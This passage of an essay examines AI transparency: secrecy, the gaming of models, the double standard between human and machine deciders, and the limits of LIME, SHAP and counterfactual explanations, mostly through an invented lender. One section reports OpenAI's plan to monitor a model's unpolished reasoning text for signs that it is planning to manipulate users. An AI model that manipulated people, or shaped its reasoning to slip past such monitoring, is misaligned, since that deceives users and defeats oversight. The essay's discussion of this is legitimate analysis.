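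They also argue that complex models are hard to game because an applicant would have to change many inputs together. This holds when a lender discloses only a list of inputs, but a counterfactual explanation removes much of the difficulty by telling the applicant which change would alter the decision. That is probably fine if the change is clearing a debt, but if it is charging a phone, the lender has shown the applicant how to game the model. The lender might also reasonably question its use of phone battery levels to judge people.

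A lender can respond to gaming by hiding a weak proxy or by finding a better one. Secrecy is usually cheaper for the lender, but Cofone and Strandburg warn that the lender's choice may not be best for society. A regulator who is told that disclosure would ruin a model could therefore ask which inputs people would change, how they would change them, and what the lender has done to replace those inputs.

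### What explanations can reveal

A lender that keeps its model secret can still reveal it through its explanations. The invented lender's points table has only four rows, so if the lender told every applicant their score, four people with different records could reconstruct the whole table by comparing letters. Telling applicants only which problem counted against them would reveal less.

Larger models can leak information in similar ways. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that one common type of explanation, which reports how sensitive an output is to each input, can reveal a model much faster than its outputs alone. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Reza Shokri and colleagues found that some explanations also help an outsider work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A person's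 presence in the data can be sensitive, for instance if everyone in it was a patient at the same clinic.

The risk depends on the type of explanation and on how many one person can collect. A rival who can request thousands of explanations poses a much greater risk than an applicant who receives one letter. A lender can limit requests and check what its explanations reveal before sending them, so these findings are a better argument for choosing the form of an explanation carefully than for giving none.

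Explanations that cite past cases create a more direct privacy problem. Telling an applicant "We refused you because you resemble these five borrowers who defaulted" might be informative, but the borrowers never agreed to have their defaults disclosed to another applicant. They may be identifiable even without their names, especially in a small town.

### Withheld reasoning text

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This reasoning text looks like an explanation, and users would often like to read it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning and withheld the full text.

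OpenAI gave three reasons for not showing users the text of a model's reasoning: user experience, competitive advantage, and its wish to monitor the text. The competitive concern is that rivals could train their own models to imitate the reasoning. As for monitoring, OpenAI hoped to read the text for signs that a model was planning to manipulate someone. It thought this would work only if it did not train the model to make the text presentable. The text might then contain objectionable material, which OpenAI did not want to show users.

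Other companies also limited how much of a model's reasoning users could see. Anthropic showed users the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but began summarising long passages when it released Claude 4 that May, citing the need to prevent misuse. Google replaced the full text with summaries for its Gemini 2.5 models the same month, and some developers complained that they could no longer see where a model had gone wrong. A company that publishes a model's parameters cannot withhold this text, because anyone who runs the model can read everything it generates.

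Suppose the lender used a language model from one of these companies to assess applications. The lender would have the decision and a summary, but not the text that the summary condenses. If the refused applicant complained, the lender could not check whether the summary had left out a remark about their postcode. Fear of imitation may justify withholding the text from millions of users, some of whom work for competitors. It is a weak reason to withhold the text of one disputed decision from an investigator. OpenAI's argument about monitoring even supports such access, since it depends on somebody reading the text. (Whether the text reflects what the model computed is a separate question.)

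### Secrets in a criminal trial

Secrecy does the most damage when it prevents people from defending their liberty. A California court convicted Billy Ray Johnson largely on the results of TrueAllele, a program that estimates whether a person's DNA is present in a mixed sample. Human analysts had found most of the mixtures inconclusive, but the program produced match statistics for 33 of them, eight of which linked Johnson to the crimes. His defence never saw the source code, which the program's maker treated as a trade secret.

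In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases. A privilege is a right to withhold relevant evidence, such as what clients tell their lawyers. Wexler says a trade secret privilege has no sound basis in history, harms defendants, and is unnecessary to protect the owner's interests. It also gives owners more protection than trade secret law does, because that law protects a firm against people who misappropriate its secrets, and a defendant who examines the evidence against them under a court's supervision is not misappropriating anything.

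The argument about manipulation is weak here because Johnson could not change the DNA in samples the police had already collected. It is somewhat stronger for a program that predicts reoffending, since a defendant might learn which answers to give in an interview, but a court can check many of those answers against records.

The remaining concern is that competitors might obtain the code. A judge can address this with a protective order. The company then gives the code to the defence's lawyers and experts, who may use it only for that case and face penalties if they pass it on. Courts already use these orders in lawsuits between direct competitors, where the temptation to misuse a secret is much greater.

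A company might reply that even a small risk of a leak would discourage it from developing such tools. Natalie Ram argues in *Innovating Criminal Justice* (2018) that secrecy isn't needed to produce well-designed criminal justice technology. Governments are the main customers for forensic software and could make access for the defence a condition of purchase. According to Wexler's 2025 CV, members of Congress have twice proposed writing the article's recommendation into law, through the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act.

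Confidentiality orders also have drawbacks. The defence needs an expert with the skill and time to read the code, and many defendants cannot afford one. The order may also bar an expert who finds a fault from telling other defendants, so several people may have to pay to discover the same error. A judge could reduce this problem by letting the expert report faults publicly without publishing the code.

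### The public, courts and regulators

The fear of copying can justify keeping a model from the public, because the public includes competitors. Courts and regulators do not compete with the lender, so for them this fear justifies only conditions on how officials store and use what they receive. The risk that applicants will game the model also justifies only such conditions, because the officials who see the points table are not applying for loans, although a careless one might leak it.

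Privacy remains a stronger reason for withholding information from officials. A past borrower may object as much to the state reading their bank records as to a neighbour reading them. But an investigator can often work with records from which the lender has removed names, or run tests on the lender's own computers and take away only the results. Security is also a concern, because someone could steal an agency's copy of a model's parameters, and the agency may guard its copy less carefully than the developer does. These concerns affect how officials should examine a system, but they do not show that everyone outside the company should be kept from examining it.

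Companies nevertheless use broad claims of secrecy to withhold information from the public with little justification. Spivack (2026), in *How private companies reaping taxpayer largesse use trade secrets to block public oversight*, reports that AI companies seeking permission to build data centres press state and local governments to withhold details as trade secrets. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, the federal government can withhold confidential business information without showing that its release would substantially harm a company's competitive position. Spivack describes a West Virginia water company that released a document with the utility regulator's free public telephone number blacked out as highly sensitive.

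In another of Spivack's cases, the bus manufacturer New Flyer had a contract worth about $500 million with the Los Angeles transit authority and had promised jobs paying up to nearly $50 an hour. A labour group asked for records of what the company actually paid, and New Flyer sued to block their release as trade secrets. After more than 18 months in court, the group obtained many of the documents and found that many workers had earned no more than $17 an hour early in the contract. New Flyer later paid $7 million to settle a fraud complaint without admitting wrongdoing. Nobody outside the company and the authority could have judged the secrecy claim without seeing the records, so someone independent has to be able to examine such material before deciding whether the public can see it.

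## The view that the box can stay closed

An outside examiner with full access to the lender's model might still be unable to explain its scores, but could measure how often they turn out right. Some philosophers think good enough results can justify using a system nobody can explain. They usually use examples from medicine, and the argument is harder to make for loans.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

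The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments without understanding how they work (reported in Funer, 2022). His examples were aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and lithium, which has steadied people's moods for decades though scientists still have only a rudimentary idea why. On this view, doctors may use an opaque model that has passed careful tests, just as they may prescribe lithium because trials show that it helps.

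London also thinks a good explanation can mislead. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning. The theory was plausible and easy to explain to patients, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes London as saying that where causal knowledge is patchy, the most important task is "careful empirical validation of an intervention's practical merits".

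A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia is a harder case for this view. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. In its training records they had died less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. London replies that the model correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a task it hadn't been tested on.

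That is right, but a test on past records would have counted the low rating for asthma as a success. The hospital would have had to try the new policy on patients to discover the danger by testing. A doctor who could read the model would have seen the problem beforehand. The comparison with drugs therefore supports a demanding test, in which researchers compare patients' outcomes with and without the model. London recommends such trials.

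### What makes a process reliable

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, calls his more general account computational reliabilism. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applied an earlier version to computer simulations, and Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025), which shares its main title with Pamuk's paper, extends it to machine learning. On this account, people are justified in believing an output if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that usually gives true outputs.

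Evidence that an algorithm is reliable can come from outside the algorithm. Durán compares algorithms to microscopes, which scientists trust because the makers applied the laws of optics, the users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can dispute what the users report. For an algorithm, the evidence includes test results, how developers handled data and errors, how well the system fits with what experts know about the subject, and whether other people have tried it and reproduced its results.

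Durán does not think accuracy alone is enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network's AUC was 0.954, which means it would correctly rank a random pair of photographs, one from each group, about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, it did no better than guessing, which suggests that it had found some real difference between the two sets. Durán argues that these results gave nobody a reason to believe a particular person was a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with any accepted science of either.

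This seems to conflict with London's examples, because aspirin had no accepted theory behind it either. The difference is probably what the tests measured. Aspirin relieved new patients' pain, which was what doctors wanted. The network sorted photographs of people the authorities had already labelled, and it may have relied on differences in how each set was collected, although Wu and Zhang tried to rule out differences such as lighting and clothing.

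A system can also be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, though reports suggested that IBM had exaggerated it. Durán says that in South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best. Hospitals there could hardly rely on the American results, although the disagreement does not prove that the program was wrong.

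Durán admits that the account does not settle how to rank different kinds of evidence or what to do when they conflict. A regulator who has to pass or fail a product would need to settle both.

### Relying on someone who knows more

People often act on conclusions they could not check. They leave their homes when a meteorologist forecasts a hurricane, and they take a doctor's advice without the years of training needed to follow all the reasoning behind it. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, suggests this trust in experts as a model for using opaque AI. In her view, people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system deserves trust, so other good evidence of trustworthiness could take its place.

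But a doctor's reasoning is hidden mainly from the patient. Other doctors can follow it, and if it is bad they can say so to the hospital or in court. With a large neural network, there may be nobody who can follow the reasoning well enough to object when it is bad.

Funer points out that even patients can question a doctor, for example by asking for the evidence and noticing whether the answers are consistent. When Covid-19 vaccines arrived, many people asked their doctors what reports of rare side effects meant for them. The doctor had to judge how far figures for large groups applied to one person. A risk score alone does not help with that judgment. A language model could answer the patient's questions, though its answers might not describe how it had reached the score. Funer accepts that accuracy is often enough, but thinks some medical decisions, perhaps most, also require transparency.

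### Whether people face a lower standard

In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords called it unacceptable to use AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless the AI could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, consider this a double standard, because people who make such decisions cannot meet it either. They quote a researcher saying that human credit checkers are more likely to approve a loan for a well-dressed applicant than for a dishevelled one. Judges give reasons, but may settle on a fair outcome first and look for a precedent afterwards. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

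Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to an explanation, but they want it to resemble the reasons people give each other rather than describe the machine's inner workings. A car insurer could tell a driver that night-time trips raised the predicted risk of an accident and that long experience lowered it. They also think the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. Systems used for parole decisions or medical screening would need certification and regular performance checks, while certification alone might be enough for a system that recommends films.

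People seem to judge decisions by humans and AI systems differently. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Courts and agencies have always had to control decision-makers whose minds they cannot inspect. They do so by requiring officials to give reasons, letting people ask for a review, and prescribing procedures such as hearings. The legal scholar Thomas Wischmeyer argues that legislators can adapt these methods to AI, so regulating its transparency is less difficult than people often assume. He adds that explanations and reasons have an effect only within institutions that can act on them.

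Some of these methods transfer to AI systems better than others. A reviewer can reconsider a refusal whether a person or a model made it, but having to write reasons can change an official's decision. An official who cannot write a convincing refusal may approve the application instead, and one who has given a reason in public is under some pressure to apply it to the next case. If software produces the score before the letter, writing the letter doesn't affect the score.

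### Four identical pairs of stockings

The classic evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one experiment, researchers pretended to run a consumer survey in a shopping mall and asked passers-by to judge four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. According to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, people preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by four to one.

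People gave reasons for their choice, but nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

The shoppers' answers may not have been as mistaken as they look. *Stranger than Fiction* suggests that position could have made the last pair look brighter to some shoppers. A shopper who said "I chose it because it was the brightest" would then have given the real reason for the choice, even though the pair was no brighter than the others. Another shopper may have taken the question as a request to defend the choice and never tried to work out its cause. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to report.

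Nisbett and Wilson doubted only people's accounts of causes. They accepted that people know what they are attending to and know their own feelings and plans better than observers do, as *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out. More recent experiments give some support to accounts of causes as well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people who chose between options such as homes to rent gave more accurate descriptions of how they had chosen than observers could. The observers also did fairly well, so some of that accuracy may not come from introspection.

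The evidence suggests that people are better at reporting the factors they deliberately weighed than influences they did not notice. A loan officer can probably say truthfully that a late payment counted against an applicant, but might sincerely and wrongly deny that the applicant's clothes had any effect. This supports Zerilli and colleagues' claim about human opacity, but it is a reason to check loan officers' decisions more carefully, not to check the software less.

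### Arguments for a stricter standard

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument of Zerilli and colleagues like this:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human deciders.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. The worry is therefore a mistake.

Hill rejects the second premise. That premise looks weak, because an applicant refused for a bad reason has a complaint whether the reason was in a loan officer's head or in a model. The conclusion is also stronger than Zerilli and colleagues need, since they object mainly to demands for a particular kind of transparency.

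Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a stricter standard for algorithms. Their example is the crash of a Boeing 737 Max in October 2018, which killed 189 people. The plane's automatic system for adjusting its angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. One could explain this the way people explain each other's actions, by saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply. That explanation would not help anyone prevent another crash, but an engineer who knew about the single sensor could add a second.

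Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for an algorithm's decisions than for another person's, because they can redesign the algorithm. They also mention that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive inspection. A lender can run its model on 10,000 invented applicants overnight, but it could not ask a loan officer to assess that many in a night. A stricter standard of testing for algorithms is therefore easy to justify, since the testing costs little and violates nobody's rights.

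They also discuss networks for which nobody can give reasons of the human kind. They imagine an image classifier that detects dogs with a complicated formula combining four pixel values. If nobody knows what the formula represents, we can't honestly translate it into a reason. They infer that people have to rely on explanations of the design for such systems. But explaining the design would do little to show why the classifier missed a particular dog. The better conclusion is that such a system needs more testing, or that people should not use it where they have to give reasons.

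Zerilli and colleagues consider the objection that one algorithm can make decisions about millions of people. They answer that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that high stakes call for high standards in both cases. However, a model repeats its mistake for everyone with the same record, while a hundred loan officers will make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one refuses may succeed with another.

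Their exception to equal treatment may prove important. They think that if AI becomes much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, regulators would probably be justified in holding it to a higher standard than they could ever apply to a person.

### One patient and the average

Suppose a diagnostic tool is right about 95% of the people who have a disease and 95% of those who do not. The tool and its numbers are invented. A hospital could use it to screen the general public, of whom 1% have the disease, or in a specialist clinic, where 20% do. For every 10,000 people tested, the results would be:

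| | Public screening | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 2,000 |
| Ill people whom the tool flags | 95 | 1,900 |
| Healthy people whom it flags | 495 | 400 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 16% | 83% |

The tool is 95% accurate in both places, but in public screening, about five out of six people it flags are healthy. A doctor who told a patient flagged in screening that the diagnosis was 95% certain would be badly wrong.

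Someone who knows how common the disease is can correct for this without opening the box. Other changes are harder to anticipate. The pneumonia detector that relied on metal tokens in X-rays would have passed any test at hospitals that used the same tokens. Testing at a new hospital might reveal the fault, but only if someone thought to do it. Someone who knew that the detector relied on the tokens could have predicted the failure. The ability to make such predictions is the best argument for explaining a system as well as testing it, because testers cannot try every situation in which people will use it.

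Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, go further and argue that opacity can deprive doctors of knowledge. In their example, an opaque system predicts whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable but cannot check this prediction, and the system might be malfunctioning. Schmidt and colleagues rely on the principle that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. Here the doctor could easily have been wrong, so even if the prediction is true, the doctor is right to believe it only by luck.

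A reliabilist could reply that doctors rarely have knowledge in such a strict sense, and that a well-tested probability is enough to act on. This seems right for many treatments. The original argument is more persuasive as a case for checking results, because a second, independent test would make the doctor's belief less dependent on luck even if both tests were opaque.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* uses a military example to show how much checking matters. An opaque system wrongly identifies an unarmed person as a threat. A soldier who reviews the video before anyone acts can see that the person has no weapon. If the same system controls an autonomous weapon, the mistake may kill someone before anybody notices. The paper warns that a human supervisor is not always a safeguard, because the supervisor may be too slow or trust the machine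 too much.

### When testing is enough

These arguments suggest that good test results can justify leaving the box closed if four conditions hold:

- Independent testers have tried the system on the task and the kind of people it is for, and it does at least as well as the alternative.
- Someone keeps measuring its results after people start to use it, including what happens to those it rejects or clears.
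- Someone can catch an individual error before it does serious harm, or the person at risk has knowingly accepted the risk.
- The person affected has no right to know the grounds of the decision.

A tool that reads scans for signs of cancer can meet them. The hospital can test it against its own radiologists and repeat the test when it buys a new scanner. Patients whom the tool flags have a biopsy, which catches most false alarms. Nobody does a biopsy on the patients it clears, so the hospital also needs to have radiologists reread a sample of those scans and to track which of those patients later develop cancer. With these checks, patients lose little if nobody can say which patterns in the image the tool responds to.

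The tool in Schmidt and colleagues' example is more doubtful. The doctor may have to wait years to learn whether a prediction was right, and treatment based on the prediction can change the outcome. If doctors give chemotherapy to the patients with the highest predicted risk, fewer of them will relapse and the tool will look less accurate than it was. The patient can still decide to rely on the prediction, provided the doctor explains how uncertain it is.

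The loan refusal fails at several points. The lender can learn how often applicants who score below 45 would repay only by approving a small random share of them. Even a good result would not show that the model was right about most of the people it refused. Suppose that of 100 refused applicants, 60 would have repaid and 40 would have defaulted. If the lender earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default, refusing all 100 forgoes $30,000 in profit and avoids $200,000 in losses. The lender is $170,000 better off, even though the model was wrong about 60 of the applicants.

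The hospital and the patient both want the right diagnosis from the scan, but the lender can be satisfied with a model that makes many mistakes harming applicants, who never agreed to bear them. Robbins, whom Ross quotes, adds that in decisions like this one someone must make sure that the model did not rely on inappropriate considerations. An accurate model may still rely on them, since a postcode might help to predict repayment precisely because it indicates race.

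An auditor can test from outside the system whether postcodes influence its decisions. But a refused applicant cannot learn from an accuracy figure that the late payment on their record belongs to someone else. The lender therefore has to disclose that it counted the payment and give the applicant a way to correct the record.

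## Whether explanations match what the model did

A refusal letter that names the late payment helps the applicant only if the late payment lowered the score. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computed. Anyone with the invented lender's four-row table can check a letter against it. A large model has no such table, so developers rely on post-hoc methods. The most common include LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. Each can give a correct answer that still misleads the applicant.

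### Three explanations of one refusal

In the lender's table, a clean record scores 60, a late payment alone scores 40, a short history alone scores 50, and both together score 20. The threshold is 45.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) uses a simple formula to approximate how the model scores records similar to one applicant's. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's record and runs the model on each. It then looks for the formula that best reproduces those scores by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points for each fact, with more weight given to copies that resemble the original.

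With two yes-or-no facts there are only four possible records. Suppose each change to the applicant's record halves the copy's weight. The best formula is then:

score ≈ 64.4 − 26.7 (if there is a late payment) − 16.7 (if the history is short)

This formula gives the applicant about 21 instead of 20, and a clean record about 64 instead of 60. No formula of this type can fit the table exactly, because the two problems lower the score by 40 points together but only 20 and 10 separately. If all four records counted equally, the formula would take off 25 and 15 points instead, and the model doesn't determine which weighting to use.

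SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It starts from a baseline, here the clean record with 60 points, adds the applicant's facts one at a time, and notes how much each one changes the score. The change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

| Order | Late payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|
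| Late payment added first | −20 (60 to 40) | −20 (40 to 20) |
| Short history added first | −30 (50 to 20) | −10 (60 to 50) |
| Average | −25 | −15 |

The two averages add up to −40, which is exactly the fall from 60 to 20. The general formula, which Popoola and Sheppard (2026) give in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, works with groups of facts instead of orders. For a model with n facts, a fact's contribution is the sum, over every group S of the other facts, of:

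[ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × (score with S and the fact − score with S alone)

Here |S| is the number of facts in the group. With two facts, the part in square brackets is always one half. With 30 facts, each contribution depends on more than 500 million groups, so a common version called KernelSHAP estimates the contributions from a sample of the groups.

The lender also has to choose the baseline, and different baselines can give different SHAP values for the same refusal, all of them correct. Developers often use the average score of a population. If the four types of record were equally common, that average would be 42.5, and the same method would give −13.75 for the late payment and −8.75 for the short history. If the lender instead compared the applicant with a borrower who had a late payment but not a short history, the late payment would contribute 0 and the short history −20.

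The counterfactual explanation is the simplest of the three. Removing the late payment gives a score of 50 and an approval, while removing the short history gives a score of 40 and another refusal.

| Method | What the applicant learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | For similar records, a late payment costs about 27 points and a short history about 17 | The threshold, and how well the formula fits |
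| SHAP | The late payment accounts for 25 of the 40 points lost, the short history for 15 | The threshold, and the score after either fact changes |
| Counterfactual | Without the late payment, the lender would have approved | The points lost to the short history |

An applicant might try to work out the missing parts from the SHAP values. Adding 25 points back to the score of 20 gives 45, but the model would give 50. That error does no harm here, but if the threshold were 48, the applicant would wrongly conclude that clearing the late payment was not enough. None of the three explanations shows that each problem lowers the score by 10 more points when the other is present.

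These explanations also do not show whether the rule is sound, since a model that deducted 25 points from applicants born under Gemini would produce equally clear ones. The applicant still does not know whether people with these two problems default more often, or whether the late payment was actually theirs.

### What an attribution can tell you

LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which give each fact in the model's input a number. People often take a positive number to mean that increasing that input would raise the model's score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for SHAP and similar methods, this reading can be no better than a guess.

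Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each fact's number depends only on that fact's own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, have both properties, but the theorem does not cover LIME.

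A SHAP value doesn't show whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the score. Suppose a lender scores people only on income, an applicant who earns $50,000 gets 40 points, and the average for the baseline population is 30. Completeness requires SHAP values to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, so the value for income is +10. That value is the same whether the score rises or falls with income around $50,000, provided the average stays at 30. An applicant who takes +10 as advice to earn a little more could therefore get a lower score.

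Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many inputs. For any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, they can construct a model that has both. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls. The theorem limits how well they can do across all the models in question:

lowest chance of recognising a rising score + lowest chance of recognising a falling score ≤ 100%

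Tossing a coin achieves 50% for each.

The theorem assumes that the input is continuous, or at least takes more than a few values. The baseline must include values outside the range the person is asking about. The model must belong to a class flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, as neural networks can. The theorem therefore does not apply to the invented lender's two yes-or-no facts, or to a model that only adds up weighted inputs.

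It is also a worst-case result, so it might not hold for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They trained ten networks on each, took 20 examples, and used explanation methods to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and simpler methods sometimes did better on the tables, but no method was much use on images.

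They propose instead to change the fact and rerun the model as many times as the question requires. A SHAP value still correctly describes how one rule divides a difference in scores, but few applicants would think to ask for that.

### How often methods disagree

Different methods can explain the same output differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had run into such disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan under one method and against refusing it under another.

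The researchers then compared six explanation methods. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the most important words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. But two other methods, which ranked single pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001. When the researchers showed people conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

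Explanation methods still disagree in recent work on credit. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but LIME ranked owning a home first and SHAP ranked it eleventh. The paper warns against averaging the two rankings, because that would produce a third ranking that neither method supports. *XALIGN* (2026) found that several methods agreed on the effects of loan length and size but not on the effect of age. It recommends presenting the effect of age as uncertain instead of forcing a single explanation.

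Even a single explanation method can give unstable numbers. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept a model fixed and grouped people's ages into bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94%, depending on the test, kept the same class and had a large change in their SHAP values. The features' order of importance barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. Grouping ages would therefore typically not have changed the main reasons listed in a letter explaining a decision, but it might have changed any percentages given.

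Two methods can disagree without either having failed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that they can be expected to agree only if they use the same baseline and alter the inputs in the same way. Otherwise they calculate different quantities, as the lender did when it compared the applicant with different borrowers. But a lender that has several defensible explanations can still choose the one least likely to attract a complaint from the applicant.

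### Stating what an explanation guarantees

One response is to attach to each explanation a statement of what the reader may conclude from it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old who is refused a loan and advised by the bank to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan assumes that being two years older will not change the bank's answer, and that a balance above $14,000 would not hurt her application. Either assumption may be false if the model is complicated, and she could not tell from the explanation.

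An explanation card adds the missing conditions. In an example based on German credit records, the card advises an applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. The advice also holds for any larger amount, regardless of the applicant's housing or other loans. It no longer holds if the applicant opens a checking account, and a new job might also change the result. To write the card, the bank has to find a range of values around the recommended change within which the model still approves. Günther and colleagues prove that people can learn nothing reliable about how the model behaves from a counterfactual with no such range, either around the suggested change or around the applicant's present record. A range can also be too narrow to be useful, so the card has to give its size.

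The invented lender could write on a short card that, without the late payment, the applicant would be approved however long or short their credit history is, because both possible scores (50 and 60) are above the threshold. The lender should also warn on the card that this holds only until it retrains the model.

Cards for SHAP are harder to write. In one example, a model predicts heart disease, and the SHAP values for age appear to rise with age among similar patients. But when Günther and colleagues increased one patient's age and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell. The contributions of other facts, such as chest pain during exercise, can also depend on age, which a chart of the age values does not show. Their card has two lines around the chart to mark how much the prediction could change. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not use the chart to predict what a change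 in age would do.

The cards make the provider responsible for explaining the limits, which is sensible because only the provider can run the necessary checks. But the reader has to trust that the provider ran the checks properly, and Günther and colleagues leave it to later research to test whether cards reduce misunderstandings.

Another approach is to rank the explanation methods. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability and whether they include every relevant fact. They weighted these properties by how strongly they thought each part of the European Union's AI Act required them. For explanations to people affected by a decision, SHAP scored highest, at 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which looks for a short rule that nearly always leads to the same decision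 in similar cases, was second at 0.68.

These figures are approximate. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for initial ratings and then revised all of them, and they say the ratings are meaningful only in comparison with one another. They gave SHAP full marks for including all the facts that matter and no others, but noted that estimates such as KernelSHAP may do worse. SHAP's score is hard to reconcile with Bilodeau and colleagues' result if "matter" means that changing the fact would change the output. A lender that chose SHAP because of its score could still mislead applicants about what to do next.

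### Showing that a decision was wrong

An applicant who wants to challenge the refusal needs more than a true account of the calculation. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual explanation methods cannot provide what else the applicant needs.

Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, which seems absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues show that even if common sense is right, this conflict proves only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant's record. The model may misjudge people who ask for $12,000 and still be right about this applicant, who asked for $10,000. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for counterfactuals and Anchors. Since most models are wrong about somebody, such a conflict is weak evidence against a particular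 decision. Common sense can also be mistaken, for example in treating a very high income as safe when it comes from unstable self-employment.

They propose three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision by the lender's own standards. The simplest is proof of an error in the record that changes the outcome, such as a late payment that belongs to someone else. Another is relevant information that the model never considered. For instance, if software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student could produce early drafts.

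The remaining kind comes from training other models in the same way, with equally good reasons for each choice. Suppose 30 out of 100 such models would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. Freiesleben and colleagues think applicants should be told this figure. It is a good reason to review the refusal, but it does not show that the refusal was mistaken, because the 70 models may be right.

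Huang and Grote (*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, 2026) also find that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to discover errors in data. The software that generates them usually looks for a small change that reverses the decision, which may have nothing to do with the error. If the lender wrote "we would have approved you if you earned $5,000 more", the applicant would not learn about the false late payment. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of changes they choose. This would mainly help applicants who already suspected an error.

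Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model treats different groups by the same criteria. That depends partly on what would have happened if a person had belonged to another group, including any effects on their income or address. Working that out from the model's inputs and outputs requires assumptions about causes in the wider world. This is a convincing argument against using post-hoc methods to certify fairness, though they may still expose unfairness.

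### When a language model explains itself

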